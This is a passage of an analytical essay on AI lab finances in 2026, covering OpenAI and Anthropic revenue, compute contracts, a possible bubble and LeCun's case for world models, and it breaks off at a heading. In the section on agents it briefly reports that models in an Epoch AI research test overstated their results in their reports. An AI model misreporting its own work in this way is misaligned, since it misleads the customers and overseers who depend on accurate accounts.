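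If OpenAI included the cost of serving free users in its cost of revenue, customers' payments covered the cost of serving all users, with $5.6 billion left over. If it counted free users as a marketing expense instead, serving them cost at most $5.73 billion, its entire sales and marketing budget. Serving everyone would then have cost up to $13.2 billion, almost exactly what customers paid. That is an upper limit, because the budget also had to cover advertising and sales staff. Only $527 million of the budget went to Microsoft, so OpenAI cannot have booked much of the compute for free users as marketing unless it bought that compute from another supplier.

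Investors would have been paying to answer users' requests only if OpenAI had recorded much of that cost as research. To erase the $5.6 billion surplus, more than half of the $10.59 billion in research payments to Microsoft would have to have been spent on answering requests. This is possible, since labs learn from how people use their models, but Zitron more plausibly reads those payments as training costs. Most likely, paying customers covered the free users in 2025 and investors covered the research.

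Free users have also begun to bring in some money. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said advertising was on course to earn $1 billion a year, according to Landymore. Spread over 1 billion users, that is about $1 per user per year, which might pay for an occasional short question but not for regular use.

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage. In the first nine months of 2026, metered billing brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion. Metered customers alone paid $7.5 billion more than Anthropic spent on all compute, including training and free use. The cloud platforms that handle over 40% of Anthropic's sales keep part of that revenue, but they would have to keep about half of what customers pay through them to erase that surplus.

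Flat-fee subscribers could still be getting a subsidy, paid for by metered customers rather than investors. Anthropic's Max plans cost $100 or $200 a month. If serving a request costs the company half the list price, it loses money on a $200 subscriber whose monthly usage exceeds $400 at list prices. For Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million output tokens, $400 covers 20 million output tokens, or fewer once input is included. Heavy users of agents can exceed this unless the plan's limits stop them.

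There cannot be enough such subscribers to make subscriptions as a whole deeply unprofitable. If subscribers had cost Anthropic twice what they paid, they would have used $13.8 billion of compute, or 73% of all the compute the company bought. That would have left only $5.0 billion for all training and for the metered customers, who paid nearly four times as much as the subscribers did. A smaller subsidy for the heaviest users, of the kind Forrester described, is quite possible.

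This also suggests that if investors became less patient, a lab would do better to tighten the limits on its flat-fee plans or show free users more advertisements than to raise its metered prices. Metered customers already pay more than their use costs, so a lab has little reason to charge them more and risk losing them to a competitor.

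## Capital spending, long-term contracts and how a bubble could burst

A lab can tighten subscription limits within days, but it has much less control over computing capacity it ordered years ahead. Those long-term contracts are the most likely way for one lab's disappointing sales to turn into the "big bubble explosion" LeCun warned of. By early December 2026, shares in AI suppliers had fallen sharply and OpenAI's sales were behind its plans. But investors were still funding the labs, and the largest cloud companies were spending more than ever.

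### How a burst would unfold

Suppose the invented lab, with its revenue of $500 million a month, expects that revenue to triple within a year and signs a contract for $1.2 billion of compute a month from then on. The supplier borrows to build the data center and has to pay its lenders $900 million a month. If the lab's revenue reaches $1.5 billion a month, the lab has $300 million a month left for other expenses and the supplier keeps $300 million.

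Now suppose revenue grows by only 50%, to $750 million a month.

1. The lab still owes $1.2 billion a month, so it loses $450 million. Its $2.4 billion in the bank lasts just over five months.
2. The lab tries to raise $5.4 billion, enough for a year. When investors thought it was worth $60 billion, it could have raised this by selling about 8% of the company. If they now think it is worth $20 billion, it has to sell 21%, and the existing shareholders bear the loss.
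3. If investors refuse, the lab asks its supplier to accept less. At $720 million a month the lab can just survive, and the supplier may prefer that to an empty building. But the supplier is then $180 million a month short of what it owes.
4. The lenders either accept smaller payments or take over the data center and look for another tenant.
5. The supplier cancels its next data center, so chip makers and builders lose orders even though they never lent the lab anything.

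The lab's existing services could be profitable throughout. It is in difficulty because it ordered capacity for customers who did not come, whereas LeCun's explanation was that labs charge too little for what they already sell.

A supplier that has invested in its customer can lose both revenue and the value of its stake. If the supplier in the example also owned 10% of the lab, its stake would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion just as its rent fell by 40%. Amazon is in a similar position. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing capacity over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* explains that the later payments depend on milestones, so Amazon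 could stop adding to its stake if Anthropic did badly, but it would still have the data centers it had built for Anthropic.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings think such ties make the arrangement fragile. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), they argue that if cheap open-weight models took the labs' customers, the cloud companies would sell less compute and also lose income from their stakes in the labs. But they point out that Google can largely pay for its own AI lab and data centers out of its advertising profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, have no such second business, so a burst would probably hurt them most.

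### How much the industry is spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 what the four largest spenders planned to put into data centers, chips and other long-lived assets that year.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Together | up to $740 billion |

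The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the plans would raise their spending by up to 80% in one year. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the four companies also use their data centers for ordinary cloud computing, advertising and their own AI products.

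By late October 2026, these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Part of it pays for capacity that the labs have ordered, so adding the labs' own commitments would count some data centers twice.

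The Next Web also reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares, even if it reports a profit. Both companies could end the shortfall by building less, but their chip suppliers and builders would then lose orders.

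Borrowing was also becoming more expensive. 中财网's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) reported in early December that the yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5% and that the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates the following week. An extra percentage point of interest on a $100 billion loan adds $1 billion a year. Alphabet could easily afford that, but a small supplier that borrowed most of the money for its data centers has little profit to cover higher interest payments.

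Many of the planned data centers may never open. Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. The research firm Bernstein, also cited by Parekh, estimates that only about 35% of the planned capacity is credible. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are former bitcoin miners that have renegotiated leases and postponed delivery. One of them, Cipher, agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns at a site in Texas.

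Such delays make the industry less likely to build far too much. But they hurt a lab whose customers do arrive, because it then has to buy capacity at short notice. Anthropic blamed such purchases for much of its third-quarter loss.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most detailed account of a lab's commitments. MarketWatch reported that at the end of September 2026, the company had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, and the rest by 2045.

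An earlier draft listed the main suppliers. The table is based on Parekh's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report on that draft, so it adds up to less than the later total.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | over $160 billion |
| Google Cloud | $111 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion |
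| Microsoft | $31 billion |
| Other cloud contracts | about $110 billion |
| Contracts still under negotiation | up to $150 billion |

Anthropic cannot cancel most of the cloud contracts, and it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Some other agreements have exit clauses, including the SpaceX contract and a $45 billion deal with Nscale that Anthropic can leave in some circumstances. These clauses protect Anthropic at its suppliers' expense, because a supplier cannot return a data center it has already built.

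The payments due by September 2027 are manageable. They come to 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute, and the company had more than twice that amount available in cash and credit at the end of September.

The payments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year, since subtracting $69.8 billion from $447.5 billion leaves $377.7 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic roughly broke even with $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. At that ratio, to break even on $116 billion of compute a year, it would need about $200 billion of revenue, three times the $67.8 billion it would bring in over a year at its third-quarter pace.

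The next table shows how much revenue would come in over those 39 months if it grew at different steady rates from its level in the third quarter of 2026.

| Revenue growth per year | Average revenue per year, October 2027 to December 2030 | Left after the committed payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | −$48 billion |
| 21% | $116 billion | $0 |
| 30% | $144 billion | $28 billion |
| 45% | $200 billion | $84 billion |
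| 100% | $559 billion | $443 billion |

Anthropic therefore needs to grow by about 45% a year to reach $200 billion. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The company does not expect to keep up that pace and warned in its prospectus that it "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

The $200 billion target assumes that staff, sales and other expenses grow at the same rate as compute costs. In the third quarter, excluding the donation charge, those expenses ran at about $23 billion a year. If they stayed at that level, Anthropic would break even on about $139 billion of revenue, which would require growth of just under 30% a year.

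Other simplifications could make the target too high or too low. Payments may be much higher in 2030 than in 2027, which the average doesn't show. Cash payments in a given year can also differ from the expense in that year's accounts, and Anthropic will probably buy more compute than it has committed to so far. But newer chips and better software may let it earn more from each dollar of compute, as it did in the second quarter.

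A company with large reserves can survive years of weak revenue. If Anthropic's revenue never grew again and its other expenses stayed at $23 billion a year, it would need about $256 billion beyond its revenue by the end of 2030. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September and sold shares for up to $93.5 billion in November, so its money would last until the autumn of 2030. If revenue halved at once and stayed there, the money would last until about mid-2029. Both dates are optimistic, because existing shareholders may have received some of the money from the share sale and lenders could withdraw unused credit. Even so, Anthropic would have years to renegotiate its contracts.

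OpenAI has promised more by 2030 and earns less. 中财网 puts OpenAI's compute commitments up to 2030 at $750 billion, its cash at just over $130 billion and its run-rate revenue in November at about $50 billion. Spread over four years, the commitments come to about $188 billion a year, almost four times that revenue. OpenAI's sales would have to grow by about 70% a year just to pay for the compute, with nothing left for staff. If revenue stayed flat and the payments were equal each year, OpenAI's cash would cover the gap for less than a year. The payments are probably smaller at first, which gives it more time. 中财网 expected OpenAI to use about $45 billion of cash in 2026, well above the projections Cape Fear Advisors had cited.

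In April 2026, two months before LeCun's warning, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told other executives that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Capital Brief's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. She and Altman responded that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to Tom's Hardware's *Market slumps as OpenAI reportedly misses internal targets for active users*. That reply does not address whether the company could pay for the computing.

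### How much revenue would justify the spending

Paying the bills is a lower standard than earning a good return on the money. Several analysts have estimated how much revenue would make the industry's investment worthwhile. A simplified version of the calculation is:

Required yearly revenue = yearly cost of the investment ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

The yearly cost has to cover both repayment of the investment over the equipment's working life and a return for investors. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical $1 trillion of data centers, ignoring taxes.

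| Working life | Yearly return | Share of revenue left after running costs | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 50% | $528 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | 50% | $804 billion |
| 8 years | 10% | 50% | $375 billion |
| 5 years | 6% | 50% | $475 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | 60% | $440 billion |

Estimates of the revenue needed depend most on how long the chips are expected to last. Expecting them to become obsolete in three years rather than eight more than doubles the estimate.

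Bernstein and Cummings estimated in September 2026 that the largest spenders need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their investments in AI infrastructure. They call their estimate speculative because it depends on judgments about discount rates (how much less future income is worth than present income), depreciation, taxes and the path of revenue. A separate analysis by Callum Williams, published in The Economist in July, found that AI revenues were growing fast but not fast enough. Williams later compared several such estimates. According to Bernstein and Cummings, those estimates agree on how much more AI revenue companies will need by 2030, which is $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year, or five to six times a generous estimate of what they earn now.

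If revenue rose to $2.4 trillion in 2030 and then stopped growing, it would total about $20 trillion over ten years. That is somewhat more than the range Bernstein and Cummings estimated, which they joke was too low.

The agreement between the estimates suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it is weaker evidence for the assumptions. Analysts who assume similar chip lifespans and returns will get similar answers even if chips actually last much longer or wear out sooner.

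The source of the revenue also matters. If a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $58 of that on compute from Amazon, the two companies record $158 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from a user of AI. When OpenAI pays a supplier with money it raised from investors, the supplier records revenue even though none of it came from users. The cloud companies could therefore meet their targets for a few years while the labs lost money, then miss them as soon as investors stopped funding the labs.

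Bernstein and Cummings call the sector a financial bubble, but they do not think AI is worthless. Cummings expects trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but later than the investments require. LeCun made a similar point in London in November 2025.

Justifying share prices takes even more revenue than meeting the contracts. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion made sense only if the company had a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching that range from the third-quarter pace requires growth of 52% to 63% a year. Investors later valued the company much more highly. Anthropic's share price could therefore collapse even if the company paid every supplier on time.

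### Growth, and what a used data center is worth

People who expect the spending to pay off can point to rapid revenue growth. For revenue to increase five to six times between 2026 and 2030, it would have to grow 50% to 57% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times what it was a year earlier. Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue rose 1,127% while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 382%, according to MarketWatch. If the industry grew at a quarter of the labs' rate, its revenue would reach $2.4 trillion well before 2030.

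Growth on that scale is easier from a small base. At the third-quarter pace, the two labs' revenue is less than 5% of $2.4 trillion, so other companies or entirely new uses of AI would have to supply most of the rest. Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers, with two customers providing about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Parekh writes that Microsoft and Meta have already cut their spending on Anthropic's model Claude, and Bernstein and Cummings add that AT&T and other large companies are switching some of their work to open-weight models.

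A second argument is that data centers keep their value if the original tenant leaves. Each month, the supplier in the invented example receives $1.2 billion in rent and owes its lenders $900 million, so it can still pay them if it finds a new tenant at 75% of the old rent. xAI did something similar with its data centers in Memphis. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported its first profit as a public company in October, and Parekh attributes the profit to the AI business. Rents for older chips were also rising in October.

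These examples come from a shortage, however, when a supplier can easily find another tenant. In a burst, several labs would give up capacity at once and the rest would buy less, so rents would fall just when suppliers needed new tenants. If rents fell by 40%, the supplier in the example could not pay its lenders even with every chip in use. The buildings and power connections would probably be worth more than the chips by then, because they last longer and take years to replace. Reletting therefore protects suppliers well if one lab fails but poorly if demand falls across the industry.

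### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Doubts about OpenAI's sales moved share prices in April and returned in the autumn. In October, OpenAI's lower estimate of its run-rate revenue caused what Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) called a "revenue scare". On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

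Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that investors worried AI spending, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for 2026, was not producing returns quickly enough. They also feared political obstacles to new data centers and were unsettled by turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Only the concern about returns bears directly on LeCun's argument.

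Another sharp fall came on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. OpenAI's run-rate revenue in November was about the same as in September and nearly 20% below the internal target, according to 中财网. The table compares the reactions to this news and the April report. The April figures come from Capital Brief and were taken during the trading day.

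| Company | Link to AI spending | Fall in April 2026 | Fall on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | owns about 11% of OpenAI | 9.9% | – |
| CoreWeave | rents out AI chips | 2.8% | over 11% |
| Nebius | rents out AI chips | – | over 11% |
| Arm | designs chips | 6.3% | 9% |
| Oracle | builds and rents out data centers | 3.4% | about 8% |
| Nvidia | makes AI chips | over 3% | nearly 8% |

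Shares in companies that rent out chips fell furthest in December, as one would expect if investors feared that labs might not pay for their capacity. Nvidia's fall is harder to interpret because Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) links it partly to a report by the news site Semafor that the company might delay a quarterly filing.

Anthropic sold its shares in the middle of this decline. On 10 November it withdrew details it had circulated of a sale at $70 to $80 a share and told bankers the pricing was inaccurate, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026). Nine days later it went public at $83. The banks then used an option to buy more shares, which raised the proceeds from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits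 $119.5bn* (2026) uses a wider count and puts the total at $119.5 billion.

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 |
| 24 November | below $83 |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 |
| 4 December, close | about $126 |

Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) gives the first-day close, and Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reports the fall below the offer price. On the morning of 4 December, the shares reached a record $124.17 and then dropped within minutes, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). They recovered to close 4.1% up on the day, according to 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated. The closing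 price in the table, calculated from those two reports, is about 50% above the offer price.

The recovery is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic's business than it looks. The shares were due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. Reuters cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Investors who expected this had a reason to buy beforehand, whatever they thought of the company's prospects.

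The sell-off did not amount to the burst LeCun described. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua, almost unchanged from a month earlier. After the dot-com boom, the index lost more than three quarters of its value. Chip rents, which fall when labs give up capacity, had been rising in October, and Anthropic had just completed its record share sale.

OpenAI, however, had reached the early stages of the process. Its revenue had not grown for at least two months, its commitments had not shrunk, and it was seeking money on worse terms than it had hoped for. It had also postponed its own share sale until 2027. Growth may well resume, since two months is a short period and OpenAI's business had nearly tripled in the year before.

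The reported cause of OpenAI's shortfall also differs from the one LeCun gave. 中财网 attributes the shortfall to GPT-6.2 being less popular than earlier models and to Anthropic winning business customers from OpenAI. Higher prices, one of LeCun's two remedies, would probably have driven more business customers away.

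## LeCun's technical case against language models, and his stake in the alternative

LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at coding and structured reasoning, but he says the systems that do this best cost far more to run than users will pay. He also told CNBC that he did not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems" until developers based them on world models, according to TechSpot. Reliability matters to his economic argument because an agent that often fails is worth less to customers and costs more per completed job.

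By late 2026, LLM agents were far more reliable at computer work than LeCun's best-known argument implies they could be. World models had done well in some robot experiments, but AMI Labs had not announced any benchmark results of its own.

### Errors that accumulate

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he argued that this makes LLMs "doomed". Suppose every token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the answer never recovers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

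P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun wrote on his slide that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

The same formula can also support optimism about LLMs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used it to calculate how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls below a chosen level, *s*. If *p* is the accuracy of each step, the number of steps is ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

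| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 99% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, makes tasks ten times as long possible. But the last column shows that a customer who needs 99% reliability can only give the agent tasks about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

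All these figures depend on the assumptions that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that the assumptions fit systems that check their own work. A coding agent, for example, can recover from an error by running its tests, finding the bug and fixing it.

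In an experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Without reasoning first, even the best open-weight model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones. LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate, so in this respect the models did worse than it implies.

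Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. These models still write one token at a time, so developers greatly reduced the problem without the redesign LeCun thought necessary.

Theorists disagree about whether a basic limit remains. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that growing errors come from imperfect training rather than from next-token prediction itself. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) supports LeCun with a proof that an unbroken run of reasoning must break down beyond some critical length. But the proof assumes that uncertainty builds up in a particular way, and the paper finds that splitting the work into shorter segments helps. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues add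 in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so a long answer has far fewer risky points than its length suggests.

LeCun has changed how he presents his case. In his 2024 slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs were not good for. In the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he leaves out the formula and begins by asking why AI that can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad cannot clear the dinner table.

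### What reliability costs

Reasoning, repeated attempts and checking all make LLMs more reliable, but they also use more computation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, the majority will be right 84% of the time, but this takes five times the computation. LeCun's complaints that LLMs are unreliable and that they are expensive therefore overlap, because making them more reliable in these ways also makes them more expensive to run.

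If someone checks every attempt and the agent retries after each failure, the average cost is:

Cost per finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

The next table uses an invented job for which each attempt costs $2.

| Success rate | Automatic check for $1 | Check by a person for $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.00 | $34.00 |
| 90% | $3.33 | $18.89 |

If the finished job is worth $20 to the customer, an agent that succeeds half the time is a bargain with the automatic check, but with the human check the job would cost $30 even if the lab gave its tokens away. For work that only a person can check, labs would increase sales more by making agents more reliable than by making them cheaper.

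### What LLM agents could do in 2026

Agents have done especially well at writing software, which is easy to check automatically. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so by LeCun's formula long proofs should nearly always fail. But a program can reject a faulty proof, and the model can try again.

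The UK AI Security Institute provides a rare figure for the cost of a long task. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, much less than a company would expect to pay security experts for similar work. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. Still, $168 for a task this hard is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the best systems cost far more than users would pay.

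ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to LeCun's idea of intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems with little or no training. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Model, November 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
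|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

Mowshowitz relayed these scores in two articles that month. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that performance still depends heavily on the software around the model. But an increase from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months is strong evidence against the view that LLM-based systems cannot handle new problems. It is weaker evidence that they can handle new problems in the physical world, because the test environments run on a computer and failed moves cause no physical damage.

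Agents did much worse at open-ended research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated these results, so a customer would also have had to pay an expert to check them. LeCun's doubts about reliability and cost still apply to this kind of work.

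### The missing model of the world

LeCun's second objection is that a model learns too little about physical cause and effect from text. In his April slides, he estimates that an LLM trains on about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes alone. He made the same comparison at a Paris conference in July, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

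LeCun's comparison of the data seen by a child and by an LLM is not solid enough to support much. In 2024 he said the child had seen 50 times more, but his later figures make it only about 1.2 times. Training sets had grown, but most of the change came from his lowering the assumed capacity of each optic nerve fiber from ten bytes a second to one. Bytes are also a poor measure of learning, since what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. His better evidence is that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI that passes the bar exam still cannot do household chores.

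LeCun also says that LLM agents go straight from a situation to an action, without predicting what the action would do. For him, a world model is what allows an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Other researchers use the term more broadly. World Labs, AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's company, calls its *Atlas* (2026) a world model, and it generates images, video and 3D scenes. LeCun writes in his slides that a world model should not be a video generator.

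### How the joint-embedding architecture works

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A JEPA predicts a summary of what will happen rather than every detail. For example, a model that predicts video has to fill in each leaf on a tree moving in the wind, while a JEPA can ignore the leaves if they do not affect the task.

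Meta's robot system, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe in *RoboJEPA* (2026), shows how this works in practice.

1. **Encoding.** An encoder converts camera images into a representation, which consists of 1,664 numbers for each small patch of the image.
2. **Prediction.** A second network, the predictor, takes the recent representations, the robot's position and a proposed action, and calculates the next representation. In training, it learns to reduce the difference between its prediction and the encoder's output for the next real image. Feeding predictions back into the network lets it predict several steps ahead.
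3. **Planning.** The encoder also converts a photograph of the desired result. The planner then searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that goal:

Best plan = the actions that minimize |predicted final representation − goal representation|

The planner starts with random sequences of actions, keeps the most promising ones and tries variations on them. The robot carries out the first action, takes new pictures and plans again. LeCun's design adds "guardrail" terms to the formula so that unsafe plans score badly.

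In an invented example, the representation has only two numbers, the positions of a gripper and a cup along a table. The gripper is at 9 cm and the cup at 5 cm, and the goal is to have both at 9 cm, so the total distance from the goal is 4 cm. To fetch the cup, the gripper first has to move to 5 cm, which increases the distance to 8 cm, and carrying the cup back then reduces it to 0. A planner that looks only one move ahead would leave the gripper where it is, so even a simple task like this requires planning several moves ahead.

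A JEPA can collapse during training, meaning that its encoder produces the same numbers for every image. The predictor is then always right, but the system is useless. RoboJEPA prevents this by using an encoder that Meta had already trained and leaving it unchanged. In *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train the encoder and predictor together and add a term that forces the encoder's representations to spread out. Their model has 15 million parameters, and one chip can train it in a few hours.

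Predicting summaries also saves computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier Meta JEPA planned each action in about 16 seconds, while a system that generated images took about four minutes.

### What world models have achieved

Several papers from 2026 measured how often robots with world models succeeded. Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA on a real robot arm. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* added a second model that sets intermediate goals for the first. *Slot-JEPA* represented a scene as separate objects. *World Action Planner* combined a vision-language model (an LLM that also processes images) with a world model. The table also includes π0.5, a leading robot model that follows instructions in words.

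| System | Task | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, largest version | Grasp an object | 67% | π0.5: 5% |
| RoboJEPA, largest version | Lift an object | 50% | π0.5: 0% |
| RoboJEPA, largest version | Pick up and place | 27% | π0.5: 53% |
| Hierarchical planner | Pick up and place a cup | 70% | Same method without hierarchy: 0%; π0.5: 68% |
| Slot-JEPA | Four kinds of arm task | 86% | Earlier Meta JEPA: 35% |
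| World Action Planner | Put a can in a basket | 60–70% | Vision-language model alone: 10% |

The comparisons with π0.5 are rough because it received written instructions, while the JEPA systems received a picture of the goal. π0.5's 0% score for lifting may partly reflect how rarely "lift" appeared in its training data. *La-JEPA* (2026), which learned only from demonstrations of the four tasks it was tested on, performed about as well as π0.5 overall.

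The World Action Planner result is the best support for LeCun's claim that agents need to predict what their actions will do. The vision-language model kept hitting the rim of the basket, and it succeeded six or seven times as often once it could preview the movement. But the system still uses a language model, and its world model works by generating images, an approach LeCun rejects. His case for world models is therefore stronger than his case for JEPA or for abandoning LLMs.

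None of these robots is reliable. The hierarchical planner failed in three of every ten attempts with the cup, which is too often for a household robot that handles dishes. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* states that world models' prediction errors compound over long tasks, the same problem LeCun identified in LLMs. Its remedy is to divide the task into shorter parts, much as LLM agents do.

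World models may be at an earlier stage. The largest RoboJEPA training run took 9.5 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of 10^26, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. At the chip prices used earlier for Anthropic's models, that run would have cost about $180,000. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction improved steadily with more computation, but that their largest models were close to the limit of what their data and training method allowed. Spending more on chips might therefore not be enough without more robot data.

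By mid-November 2026, AMI Labs had announced no products, models or benchmark results, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, and its leaders did not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Researchers connected with AMI have published papers, but FutureSearch found none reporting a result that beat a frontier LLM's on a widely recognized test. FutureSearch estimated a 15% chance that AMI would achieve such a result before 2028.

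The frontier labs are moving into AMI's field. FutureSearch reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on a test of reasoning about physical tasks and that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65% on a simulated robot test.

### Why the labs' finances are a separate question

A lab can have an excellent model and still miss its revenue target, as OpenAI did in the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

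Better world models also might not hurt the labs. If a company built a reliable household robot, programmers would still pay for coding agents. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and LLMs "complementary". Labs could build world models themselves, and Google DeepMind already has one, Genie 4.

The technical dispute matters most for revenue the labs have not yet earned. They signed long-term contracts on the assumption that customers will give agents much more work. If agents remain unreliable in work that people have to check, that revenue may come too late to pay for the data centers, even if coding agents continue to sell well.

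### LeCun's stake

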